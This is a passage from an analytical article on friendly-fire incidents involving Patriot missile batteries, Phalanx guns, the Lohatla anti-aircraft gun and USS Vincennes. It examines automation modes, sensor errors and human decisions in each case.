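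Central Command found that soldiers had violated "proper procedures for obtaining launch status" but did not publicly identify those procedures. It had found no such breach by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, as American Forces Press Service reported. Hawley does not mention the violation and maintains that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The missing detail matters because, if the procedure was to leave automatic mode before readying the launchers, somebody skipped the step that made the safeguard work. If it only required another officer's consent, the order to ready the launchers would have been just as dangerous with that consent.

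The public record is unlikely to settle this. The Army classified its boards' reports, and both the Army and Central Command declined to add to their official statements when MIT Technology Review asked. Riggs's sources said none of the battalion's data recorders had been working. Those sources were wrong on at least one point, because they told him that the Tornado had appeared as a cruise missile, while the RAF Board found that it had appeared as an anti-radiation missile.

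### Why the missile looked real

Two batteries and a command centre agreed that they were tracking a missile, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether their errors were independent. If each battery showed a false missile on one night in 100 and the causes were unrelated, both would do so on the same night only once in 10,000 nights. If the same interference affected both radars, both might do so as often as one night in 100, and the second report would then add nothing to the first. The batteries had the same kind of radar and similar software, and on Postol's theory they were also interfering with each other.

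The battalion had good reason to doubt its screens. Before the invasion, Riggs repeatedly saw false missiles appear on them in Kuwait. Once, soldiers in the operations centre were watching the symbol of an incoming missile when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and yelled at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Officers reported the false tracks up the chain of command every day. Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce them for practice. A Patriot battery in Jordan had experienced similar trouble, but an internal Army review later found that nobody had warned the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

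Automation bias describes this case better than the Tornado case, because these soldiers had seen the system fail. But according to Riggs's sources, the symbol resembled none of the earlier false tracks. Several batteries were following it, and the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on the battery's own position.

Automation bias explains why the officers believed the missile was real and wanted the launchers ready, but not why the launchers fired, because according to Hawley no one approved the shot.

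### How an order to prepare became an order to fire

Whether a Patriot battery can fire depends on its engagement mode and the status of its launchers. Based on Hawley's description of the system, the table shows what happens when a track on the screen already meets the conditions for firing.

| Engagement mode | While launchers are on standby | After the order "ready" | What a launch still requires |
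|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing fires | The system recommends the target | An operator must press ENGAGE |
| Automatic | Nothing fires | The system fires | Nothing |

While the launchers are on standby, the battery behaves the same way in both modes, so nobody can tell from its behaviour which mode it is in. The difference appears only after someone orders the launchers off standby, when it is too late to check which mode is set.

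The standby rule added a human step, since without it a battery in automatic mode would have fired on the false track with no order. In his 2004 presentation, Bertuccelli contrasted management by exception with management by consent, in which the system waits for approval. The standby rule turned management by exception into something like management by consent. The order to ready the launchers served as consent, though the officer who gave it thought he was only making preparations.

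Hawley leaves open whether the director knew that the batteries were in automatic mode. If he didn't, his error was mode confusion in the strict sense, and an easy mistake to make, since he was at the battalion's command post and the mode was a setting in the batteries. Or he may have known the mode but forgotten, with a missile apparently seconds away, what readying a launcher would do in it. A clearer display of the mode would help if he didn't know it, but perhaps not if he forgot what it did.

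Breaking Defense compares the shootdown with the loss of Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. When the airspeed sensors failed, the aircraft switched to an emergency mode. A co-pilot kept pulling back on the stick, an input that the computers would have overridden in normal flight but now allowed, and the aircraft stalled. In both cases a familiar action had a different effect because the mode had changed. But the Air France crew had to cope with an automatic change during an emergency, whereas the Patriot arrangement was deliberate, and commanders had up to ten days to make sure that everyone who might order launchers to ready knew what the order now meant.

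The mistake also used up the time in which someone might have caught it. Patriot operators could call up more data on a track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but Riggs's sources said the missiles were launching before anyone could check. Meanwhile, the other F/A-18, still in the air, also began to appear as a ballistic missile on the screens of a battery about 100 miles to the south. That battery had orders to launch too, but its officers waited, looked at the flight data and held fire.

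If this is accurate, operators could catch the error by pausing to check the speed, which the standby rule was meant to allow. A pause still might not have saved White, because the southern battery was much further from the apparent threat and had more time, while the crew near Karbala believed the missile was about to hit them. Their officers might well have used a few extra seconds to order the launch themselves.

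### Standing permission or initiative

Of all Patriot launches, this one comes closest to the machine acting on its own initiative. Nobody pressed ENGAGE, the senior person involved wanted to wait, and the missiles hit something that, according to Hawley, neither the crew nor the fire-control software had selected.

The launch was still exactly what the software had standing permission to do. People had authorised it to fire on ballistic missiles, and it had a track labelled as one. Other people had kept the launchers on standby until an officer released them. A system with an aim of its own would probably have looked for a way round that restriction, but the software did not. It fired once the last condition was met, as it would have at any time since the Tornado shootdown under the same conditions.

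The permission covered only real ballistic missiles, though, and there wasn't one. The software applied its rule correctly, but interference had corrupted its information about what was in the air, so this part of the accident was a failure of sensing.

Whether the seeker malfunctioned is harder to judge. Hawley treats its lock on White's jet as bad luck, since the missile was built to find an object near the end of its path and did so. Postol thought the seeker was faulty. He argued that an interceptor should search only a limited area, but the missiles that hit friendly jets in 2003 made large course corrections to reach targets on very different paths from the ones they had launched against. He had no access to the classified reports, and the public evidence is not enough to settle the disagreement. Neither explanation involves a machine forming a purpose. A fault in the seeker would need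 a technical repair, whatever changes were made to the crew's orders.

### Firing at nothing in January 1991

Patriot batteries in automatic mode had fired at false targets twelve years earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a review of missile alerts in the 1991 Gulf War, lists 20 false detections by Patriot, beginning on 18 January. The batteries fired at only some of them, but launched 22 missiles at false targets by one count and 24 by another, about one in seven of the 158 Patriots they launched during the war.

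The cause was stray signals from American equipment and other sources, including radar planes, jamming pods on fighters and airport radars. The back of the Patriot radar was open to this noise, and faulty software processed it as targets. The Department found that in the first days of the air war, soldiers had no part in the decision to fire. Units then switched to a mode in which operators decided whether to fire. The Department called this mode manual, but it corresponds to Patriot's semi-automatic mode.

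The U.S. Department of Defense found no sign that batteries engaged false targets after 23 January, and thought the likely reason was software changes and makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars. The change of mode may also have helped. The Department's sources include an Army summary, dated 24 January, on engagement modes against ballistic missiles, so the change may have come at about the same time as the other fixes, and nobody can say how much each contributed.

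These errors were also hard to notice, because a false track that disappears after an interceptor explodes looks like a successful intercept. On 18 January, two days before Iraq's first ballistic missile attack on the Kuwait theatre, an Army unit credited a Patriot battery at Dhahran with shooting down a Scud. The crews near Karbala had the same experience in 2003. In both wars, such "kills" would have made crews more confident that the next false track was real.

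Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991, but no shootdown. A change in missiles may partly explain the difference. The older Patriot missile was steered by the ground radar, so one that flew towards a false track would usually reach empty sky. A PAC-3 has its own seeker and can hit whatever real object is nearby. An error that mostly wasted missiles in 1991 could therefore be more dangerous in 2003.

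After the Tornado shootdown, commanders could have used the earlier remedy of taking away the software's authority to fire. They had a reason to hesitate, because Hawley himself considers semi-automatic mode too slow for ballistic missiles. Crews kept engaging Scuds in 1991 after operators took over the decision, but that is weak evidence that the slower mode was good enough, because congressional investigators later concluded, according to NBC News, that Patriots had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds. The standby rule was meant to keep the speed of automatic mode while adding a human check. It could have worked if the order that released the launchers had come after the check.

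### The reprimand and the reforms

An Army board of inquiry held that the tactical director had enough evidence to terminate the engagement after the missiles launched, and recommended that a general reprimand him for not doing so. Hawley thought this unwarranted and said the board showed hindsight bias by judging the decision on what it learned afterwards.

The timing supports him. If White's father is right, the missiles destroyed the jet within ten seconds of White seeing them launch. In that time, the director would have had to realise that his order had caused a launch, doubt a track that two batteries had confirmed, and get an abort order to the crew. If the recorders were broken, the board would also have had trouble establishing what his display showed. It is unclear whether anyone issued the reprimand. Central Command's spokeswoman told the Post that "no disciplinary action was warranted".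 White's father, a former Air Force pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, reacted more drastically. According to Hawley, it removed their authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for every engagement. Bertuccelli gave the total flight time of an Iraqi Al Samoud missile as three to four minutes, and a battery would have only part of that time to detect the missile, request permission and get an answer. Hawley thought the order took Patriot out of the war. No one was harmed as a result, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles for Patriot to engage. In 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in force.

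Other accounts describe a less complete ban. According to an article by Trench Art on a clash between an F-16 and a Patriot battery in the same war, which draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable. Riggs's sources said that on the day after White's death, the same battery saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once and lost contact with the battalion, but still had authority to fire. Its officers no longer trusted the display and did not fire. Either the Air Force's ban came later than that or these sources were wrong about the battery's authority. Launchers that were ready and in automatic mode would have fired, so the battery must already have changed at least one of those settings.

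The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists several fixes, including satellite radios to connect battalion command posts with the headquarters that identifies aircraft and authorises engagements, and software to classify objects better and match up different radars' tracks. Both the radios and the software address real weaknesses, but neither would have shown the director what his order would do.

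A more ambitious reform moved the decision to fire out of the battery's shelter. Around 2006, the Army tested upgraded software along with a Fire Coordination Center, a larger team at the battalion's command post that resembled the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley saw this as an admission that two people in a van could no longer do the job. But the order that led to White's death came from the battalion, so a larger team there would have helped only if someone on it had known which mode the batteries were in and had time to speak up.

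Conditions for friendly fire persisted in that test, including dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections. Army evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided for. According to Hawley, those who requested its release to units nevertheless mostly ignored these problems.

By 2017 he could point to some real improvements. The Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong and had added oversight to the decisions that lead to a launch. Training covered incidents like those of 2003, and instructors taught operators how to query the system to test its classification of a track. But the Army had not lengthened training by much, and it had added most of the new material to old courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient at running an air battle. In tests of later software, crews continued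 to produce incidents like those of 2003, especially in unexpected situations for which they had not trained.

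## Phalanx guns that hit friendly forces, and a ship that kept its gun off

Unlike Patriot software, Phalanx software does not label an aircraft friendly or hostile before the weapon fires. The gun's designers built it for the last mile of a missile's flight towards a ship, and they treated almost anything fast and incoming at that distance as an enemy.

### Firing without an order

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20 mm cannon on a swivelling mount that carries its own two radars. One radar searches for targets, and the software tests whether each contact is getting closer, whether its speed falls within a set band, and whether its path could hit the ship. If a contact passes these tests, the second radar tracks it, the mount swings round and the gun opens fire. The radar then tracks both the target and the outgoing bullets, and the software adjusts the aim to bring the two together. When the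 target breaks up or no longer passes the tests, the gun stops and the search resumes.

Early versions of the Phalanx fired 3,000 rounds a minute, and later ones fire up to 4,500, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The early magazine held just under 1,000 rounds, enough for about twenty seconds of firing.

The tests don't check identity, and the gun sends no IFF query, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can pass the same tests as a missile. The crew controls the gun mostly by choosing its mode. In manual mode, as in Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system waits for an operator to fire. Switching to automatic gives the gun permission to shoot anything that comes within range and passes the tests, until someone withdraws that permission.

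Navies accepted this for the sake of speed. The Los Angeles Times' *SHIELDING U.S. WARSHIPS* describes a layered defence in which Phalanx comes last, at one mile, after missiles, jamming and decoys have failed. The Iraqi Silkworm fired at an American battleship in 1991 was travelling at 605 knots, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Jarrett (FFG-33)*, and would have covered that mile in five or six seconds. An operator who took three seconds to check the contact and press a button would have used half that time.

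The gun's short range also makes automatic mode less dangerous than it is on Patriot, because an aircraft has to come very close before the gun will fire. But bullets that miss keep going, and the tests cover only the target and the ship carrying the gun, not what lies behind the target.

### USS Jarrett fires at a cloud of metal strips

On 25 February 1991, during the ground war in Kuwait, the battleship USS *Missouri* was bombarding Iraqi positions from offshore, with the frigate USS *Jarrett* among its escorts. That day *Missouri* launched chaff, thin metal strips that reflect radar and lure a missile away from its target. *Jarrett*'s Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a burst at the chaff, and some of the bullets hit *Missouri*.

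The US Department of Defense described the damage in GulfLINK's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, part of a review of troops' exposure to depleted uranium. *Missouri*'s former executive officer, the ship's second-in-command, estimated that four rounds had hit. The ships were two to three miles apart, so the rounds had lost most of their energy, and all but one bounced off. The other went through thin metal and a guest berth. The Department recorded no casualties, though the history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island reports that shrapnel wounded one sailor.

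Two accounts differ on when this happened. The Department put it during a real attack, when Iraq fired two Silkworm missiles at the ships at 4.52 that morning. One fell into the sea, and the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* shot down the other. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts the burst in the afternoon, during a false alarm. By then *Gloucester* had left and another British destroyer, HMS *Exeter*, was with the group. *Exeter*'s crew saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up ashore, and warned of a probable missile. *Missouri* launched chaff, which came down between her and *Jarrett*.

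The incident more likely happened in the afternoon. The War Zone's version includes details missing from the Department's, including the change of escort and the source of the alarm, and it explains why film shot aboard *Missouri* that day shows two separate alerts. In that version, *Jarrett*'s gun did not engage the Silkworm in the morning because the missile was out of range. The Department's version seems to rest mainly on the executive officer's memory, years later, of a day with two alarms. Its investigators were tracing depleted uranium and had little reason to establish the exact time. They also counted one British warship in the group that morning, while the Navy's history of *Jarrett* names two.

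That history and Cox's recollection in *H-059-1* both describe the morning attack in detail, including the decoys *Jarrett* launched, but neither mentions gunfire from her. Cox was a naval intelligence officer who later directed the Navy's history office. The omission is only weak evidence that she didn't fire, because official histories tend to leave out embarrassments. *Jarrett*'s own log would settle the question.

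The timing affects how the incident counts for or against automatic mode. In the morning, a stray burst would have been a side effect of guarding against a real missile. In the afternoon there was no missile, and people had raised the false alarm. The gun also played no part in stopping the real missile, a Silkworm. Cox writes that the Silkworm had already passed its closest point to the ships when *Gloucester*'s missile hit it.

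It is less clear whether the gun was faulty. The Department wrote that it "malfunctioned", but an earlier version, GulfLINK's *TAB H*, used the word "anomaly". Neither version identifies a broken part or a software error. The War Zone simply describes the gun locking on to a chaff cloud.

Chaff slows almost at once in the air, so the speed test should have rejected it. *Missouri*'s four Phalanxes were in automatic mode during the morning attack, with chaff in the air, and did not fire, which suggests a fault in *Jarrett*'s gun. But chaff that *Missouri* launched was moving away from her and, if it fell between the ships, towards *Jarrett*. *Jarrett*'s gun might therefore have been working properly and registered the chaff as approaching, while *Missouri*'s guns registered the same cloud as moving away.

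*Jarrett*'s gun fired at *Missouri*'s chaff without anyone aboard choosing that target, and *Missouri*'s crew did not expect their decoys to draw fire from their own escort. Launching decoys and setting the gun to automatic are both sensible responses to a missile warning. If the gun was working properly, the mistake was doing both with another ship in the line of fire.

### USS El Paso and the falling drone

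A Phalanx had already killed someone in the same way in October 1989, during a gunnery exercise about 80 miles south-east of Norfolk, Virginia. Fire from the Phalanx on the cargo ship USS *El Paso* struck the assault ship USS *Iwo Jima*, killing its navigator, Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, and injuring another sailor.

At first the Navy said only that unidentified objects from the gun had hit the two men. Later writers usually say that *El Paso*'s crew had set the gun to fire at a target drone, and that the gun hit the drone, then fired again at the wreck as it fell towards the sea, with the second burst hitting *Iwo Jima*'s bridge. The Navy's inquiry does not seem to be public, so this account cannot be checked against an official finding.

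If the account is right, the gun carried out the engagement the crew ordered and then a second one they did not want. The crew considered the drone dealt with once the gun had hit it, but the software applied a narrower test, under which wreckage still falling towards the ship could count as a target. At 50 rounds a second, the gun would have fired a hundred rounds before a sailor who needed one second to notice and another to react could stop it. Keeping *Iwo Jima* out of the line of fire would have been a far better safeguard than relying on a sailor to stop the gun quickly.

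IFF would not have helped in either incident, because neither gun was aiming at the ship it hit.

### The Yugiri and the wrong end of the tow cable

On 4 June 1996, during a multinational exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, an American A-6E Intruder flew past the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* at 700 feet, towing a target for the ship's two Phalanx guns. The exercise tested how quickly the crew could identify the jet, find the target behind it and engage that target with live ammunition. The gun locked on to the jet instead, and its rounds set the engines on fire and knocked out the hydraulics. Both airmen ejected, and a boat from *Yugiri* picked them up within minutes.

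The first suspicion was a mechanical failure in the gun. The War Zone reports that the eventual finding was human error, but does not cite an inquiry report. In the usual account, an officer gave the order to fire before the jet had flown out of the gun's range. On this account, the gun worked as designed. The officer meant it to fire at the target, but the order allowed it to fire at anything that met its firing criteria, and the jet was the first object to do so.

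How bad a mistake this was depends on the length of the cable, which officials disagreed about. American officials put the target about two and a half miles behind the jet. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have passed any given point roughly 25 seconds after the aircraft, which is ample time for a careful officer to wait. A Japanese defence official told Reuters that the cable was only 100 metres long. The gap would then have been a little over half a second, too short for anyone to time an order. The longer figure is more plausible, since few pilots would agree to tow a target for live gunfire 100 metres behind them.

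Later Phalanxes have infrared and video cameras aligned with the barrels, so a crew can see what the gun is pointing at. A camera might well have saved the Intruder if someone had looked at the picture before giving the order to fire. It would have helped less with the chaff or the falling drone, because the guns fired automatically in those cases.

### USS Stark, with the gun in standby

Glenn Brindel, captain of USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf in 1987, told reporters that he normally kept the ship's Phalanx in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at harmless low-flying aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*. On the evening of 17 May, an Iraqi jet hit the frigate with two Exocet missiles, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was not at war with the United States, and Americans treated the attack as a mistake.

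A U.S. Naval Institute analysis, which draws on the Navy's investigation, describes the last minutes in detail. Lieutenant Basil Moncrief, in the combat information centre, was in charge of the ship's defence.

| Time | The Iraqi jet | Aboard *Stark* |
|---|---|---|
| 9.02 pm | Its radar locks on to the ship for several seconds | Moncrief learns that the jet should pass within four nautical miles |
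| 9.03 | Flies on | An operator asks to send a radio warning; Moncrief replies, "No, wait" |
| 9.05 | Turns towards the ship, 32.5 nautical miles away | Nobody in the centre notices the turn |
| 9.07 | Fires the first missile from 22.5 nautical miles | A lookout sees the launch, but the crew first identify it as a surface contact; Moncrief notices the change of course |
| 9.08 | Fires the second missile | The crew radio warnings, get permission to arm the chaff launchers and put the Phalanx in standby |
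| 9.09 | The first missile hits; the second follows 20 to 30 seconds later | A lookout reports an incoming missile, but nobody passes this to Moncrief |

Brindel said the crew were switching the gun to automatic when the first missile exploded. This fits the timeline, in which the gun went to standby at 9.08 and the next step came too late. He also said the gun was normally in manual, which is harder to reconcile with the Institute's account that it was off until that last minute.

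His worry about harmless aircraft was generally reasonable. Iraqi jets had flown some 330 anti-ship missions over the Gulf in nine months. They passed over American ships every day and had never attacked one, and American commanders treated them as friendly. A gun that could not tell friend from foe, left in automatic mode for weeks in such traffic, might eventually have shot one down.

The argument is much weaker for the four minutes after the jet turned. The Institute believes Moncrief should then have switched the gun to automatic, locked the ship's fire-control radar on to the jet and changed course. On its predicted path, the jet would have passed four miles away, well outside the gun's reach. The risk to a harmless pilot was therefore slight, and the reasons for accepting it grew stronger each minute.

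Automatic mode might still have failed. The first missile came in near the limit of the gun's arc of fire, perhaps along the edge of its blind zone. Phalanx searches for targets even in standby, but there is no sign that *Stark*'s detected either missile. The gun was overdue for a calibration check, although the Institute found no evidence that it was out of order. Three days earlier, in trials against simulated Exocets, a frigate of the same class had sometimes lost track of the incoming missile.

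Stopping just the second missile might have prevented the casualties, because the Institute attributes them to that missile. But Brindel said that the first explosion knocked out the ship's electronics. If that included the gun, it could have helped against the second missile only if it had been in automatic mode before the first hit.

The crew had left other defences idle besides the Phalanx. Only one weapons console operator was on watch, and the machine guns were unloaded. The operator of the equipment that detects missile radars had switched off its audible alarm because it sounded too often and distracted him. Years of false alarms teach people to ignore a warning system, so switching off the alarm was a case of trusting a machine too little. It would therefore be wrong to blame all 37 deaths on the decision to keep the gun out of automatic, but putting it in automatic at 9.05 would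 have given the crew a chance to defend the ship.

Far more people died aboard *Stark* than in the friendly-fire incidents, in which Phalanxes killed one man and destroyed one jet. That doesn't show which mode is safer, because nobody has published how many hours the guns spent in each mode or how many missiles a gun in automatic would have stopped. There was also little combat evidence of the gun's value until January 2024, when the destroyer USS *Gravely* shot down an attacking cruise missile with a Phalanx, apparently a first for the US Navy.

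Crews don't have to choose one mode for a whole voyage. During the Silkworm attack in 1991, *Missouri*'s crew switched her four guns from standby to automatic when they were warned of a missile, which is roughly what the Institute thought *Stark*'s crew should have done. *Missouri*'s guns hit nobody. According to The War Zone, *Jarrett*'s gun was already in automatic when *Missouri* launched her chaff that afternoon. Switching to automatic only on warning shortens the time in which a gun can hit friendly forces. However, a false warning creates the same danger as a real one, and the crew must act on the first signs of an attack, which *Stark*'s crew did not do.

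### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured at least fourteen during a live-fire exercise at the army's training centre at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The gun was an Oerlikon GDF-005, a twin-barrelled 35 mm weapon that can be aimed by a radar and computer or directly by its crew. *Wired* headlined its story "Robot Cannon Kills 9, Wounds 14", and writers on autonomous weapons have often described the accident as a case of a robot out of control.

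The first reports encouraged this interpretation. An army spokesman described the gun as computerised and said it had jammed before firing uncontrollably. Outside experts speculated about a software fault, but nobody had yet examined the gun.

In January 2008 the defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced that a board of inquiry had found an undetected mechanical failure. According to press accounts of the findings, the crew were using the gun in manual mode, and a small pin in the mechanism that turns it sideways had sheared. The barrels swung round while the gun was firing and sent shells into the soldiers beside it. Guns of this type fire about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, so one second of firing would have released about eighteen explosive shells.

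On that finding, Lohatla was an equipment malfunction in which automatic targeting played no part. The soldiers were standing where the barrels swung, and the same break in a gun with no computer could have killed them. Automation bias was not a factor either, since nobody was following a machine's advice.

The finding is more convincing than the early speculation because the board could examine the gun and question witnesses. But the ministry does not appear to have published the engineering evidence, so it is unclear whether the pin broke through wear, poor maintenance or weak design, and whether the earlier jam, or the crew's efforts to clear it, put extra strain on the mechanism. Outsiders also cannot check how the board ruled out a fault in the powered drive or its controls. Such a fault could also have swung the barrels, but it would not mean that a computer had selected the soldiers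 as targets, and no published evidence suggests that one did.

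## Two airliners shot down by human decision

On 3 July 1988 Captain Will Rogers of USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, fired two missiles at what he believed was an Iranian fighter. They destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile operator near Tehran fired twice at what he took for a cruise missile. It was Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, and 176 people died. Both times, a person judged the aircraft hostile and chose to fire. People who worry about automatic weapons usually ask for this kind of human decision as a safeguard.

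### Seven minutes aboard USS Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. *Vincennes* carried the Aegis system and had not been in combat before that morning. She was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats, which had shot at her helicopter, when a round jammed in her forward gun. The crew turned the ship hard at 30 knots so that the other gun could fire, and books and loose equipment fell off the desks in the combat information centre.

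Rogers had reasons to expect an attack from the air as well. Intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the 4 July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield its air force shared with airliners, and Iranian jets had taken off from there during a naval battle in April. The crew also knew that 37 sailors had died the year before on USS *Stark*, whose officers had waited too long to defend the ship.

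Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas at 10.17 am, 27 minutes late. The delay made it look more like a fighter, because Fogarty's list of F-14 patrols shows one starting at 10.30 on three of the previous four days. But an airliner was still more likely, since ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, compared with roughly one F-14 patrol.

The times below are Iranian, and the middle column comes from the ship's tapes.

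| Time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 10.17 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away at 900 feet, replying to IFF in Mode III, which airliners use | Treated it as "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10.20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still only Mode III | An operator reported a military IFF code, and others announced an F-14 |
| 10.21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer said it might be an airliner |
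| 10.22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | Rogers held fire |
| 10.23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Late in the minute, a petty officer began to report that it was descending |
| 10.24 | 12 miles, 12,370 feet | Rogers turned the firing key at five seconds past |

The missiles hit 38 seconds after he turned the key, eight miles from the ship. The airliner was at 13,500 feet and still climbing.

Fogarty calculated that Rogers had known about the aircraft for three minutes and 40 seconds when he decided to fire. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, because he was busy with the gunboats until the aircraft came within ten miles. Rogers had hesitated when the aircraft was 20 miles away because his ship could not detect any radar transmissions from it. He could not wait much longer, because his missiles were less likely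 to hit a target inside ten miles.

### How a climbing airliner became a diving fighter

Standing orders required American ships to identify every aircraft coming from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", so Flight 655 would have started with that label even if nobody had misread anything. An automatic identification rule running in Aegis that morning was much narrower, applying the label "assumed enemy" only to unknown objects flying above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more. Flight 655 was far below both thresholds.

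The mistaken identification of Flight 655 as an F-14 began with a badly designed display. One of the crew's IFF sets showed raw replies from a small patch of sky that did not move with the aircraft the operator had selected. He selected Flight 655 as it left the runway and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the set was still receiving signals from near the airfield as the airliner flew towards the ship. Fogarty thought the set had probably picked up a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas, because a layer of air over the sea was carrying signals unusually far that day. The code it received was Mode II 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The operator attributed the code to the airliner, although Aegis never attached it to the airliner's track, and he announced an F-14 over the ship's internal circuit.

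The *Vincennes* crew did not simply ignore their equipment, since they took an accurate reading from one display, applied it to the wrong aircraft, and then overlooked the correct information in the track record.

Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reviewed Fogarty's report and called the claim that the aircraft was descending the most puzzling mistake. The petty officer who relayed track data around the ship said on the circuit that the aircraft was losing height, but the tapes show no descent at any point. Three others supported him, though Crowe noted that they might not have reached that view independently.

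Navy medical officers offered a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which a man convinced that an F-14 was attacking unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Stress of that kind is plausible, and Crist mentioned testimony that the petty officer was yelling by the end. But the medical team reached Bahrain after the hearings had closed, and their diagnosis would fit almost any error in the expected direction.

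Fogarty also suggested a more mundane explanation. The petty officer may have called out only the range and his listeners may have heard it as altitude, or he may have swapped the two numbers himself. This is plausible because the range in miles and the altitude in thousands of feet were close in the last minute: 14 and 12, then 12 and just over 12, then 10 and 13. A voice calling "eleven, ten, nine" as the aircraft closed would have sounded like a report that it was losing a thousand feet a mile.

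A third explanation is that track numbers were confused. Ships in the area shared their radar pictures over a data link. *Vincennes* first reported the airliner as track 4474, but the frigate USS *Sides* was reporting the same aircraft as 4131, and the *Vincennes* system adopted that number. About three minutes later the British destroyer HMS *Manchester* used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft over the Gulf of Oman. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing and was correctly told that it was descending, but the number now referred to the strike aircraft.

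The theory of a mix-up on the data link depends on the number 4474 referring to different aircraft at different times. Fogarty rejected a mix-up because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 during the engagement, but that doesn't rule out one involving 4474. His own timeline shows that someone selected 4474 for five seconds at 10.22 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots. After the shootdown, *Vincennes* reported that the "F-14" had been flying at 445 knots, although the airliner had been flying at about 385.

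The match is some evidence for the track-number explanation, but the timing fits it poorly. The system dropped track number 4474 about forty seconds after that selection, probably before the petty officer began reporting a descent, and he repeated the report as the aircraft came closer. An outdated track number could explain one wrong answer to Rogers, but confusion of range with altitude better explains repeated ones.

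Whatever caused the error, the ship's displays made it hard to catch. The large screens that Rogers and his senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on smaller readouts at each console, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, an officer had to check the number twice and compare. The officer advising Rogers on air defence had one of these readouts in front of him, but he accepted the shouted reports because he had worked with the men making them and, as he testified, had no reason to doubt them.

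Rogers relied on that officer in turn. He had rearranged the watch for the Gulf so that his best air defence officer sat beside him. This left the ship's usual air defence post to a less experienced man who had trained only on the job. Crist thought the change removed a second check on the reports from the consoles. Another officer watched the aircraft climb and told Rogers it might be an airliner. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard, but nobody pursued the point.

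Kahn and colleagues conclude that there was too little trust in the machine. This is right about the outcome but slightly misleading about the cause, because there is no sign that anyone saw the altitude rising and decided Aegis was wrong. The senior officers trusted their colleagues' spoken reports and didn't look at the altitude themselves.

### The dispute over the official account

Crowe had at first said publicly that the aircraft was fast, low and descending. The investigation contradicted him, and Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the leaked findings blamed the crew instead of Aegis. The Pentagon then cleared the crew too. It acknowledged Navy errors but blamed Iran's actions for the disaster, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

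The reviews became more lenient as they moved up the chain of command. Crist censured one officer, Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. Fogarty had written that Iran must share responsibility for letting an airliner fly near a gunfight, but Crowe wanted Iran to bear the principal responsibility.

Fogarty and Crowe also disagreed about how much the crew's mistakes had mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information in Aegis. Crowe argued that the errors were not critical, because even without the F-14 report the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings. In his view, an attacker could also climb, use a civilian code or fly in an airway.

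Crowe is more persuasive about each error taken alone than about all of them together. With correct information, Rogers would have seen an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian airway and sending only an ordinary Mode III code. He had already held fire at 20 miles while believing it was an F-14. Crist thought the report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

The airliner's failure to answer radio warnings is weaker evidence of hostility than Crowe suggested. American ships sent nine warnings, five of them on a military distress frequency that the regional command had briefed captains airliners would not answer. Some of these five addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". On the civilian frequency, *Vincennes* called an unknown or unidentified aircraft and gave its course and speed. Only the last warning, sent by *Sides* about a minute before Rogers fired, included the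 aircraft's IFF code, which could have told the pilot that the call was for him. Fogarty found the warnings ambiguous and thought the pilot was probably too busy talking to two air traffic controllers to monitor the distress frequency. Crowe nevertheless called the failure to respond negligent.

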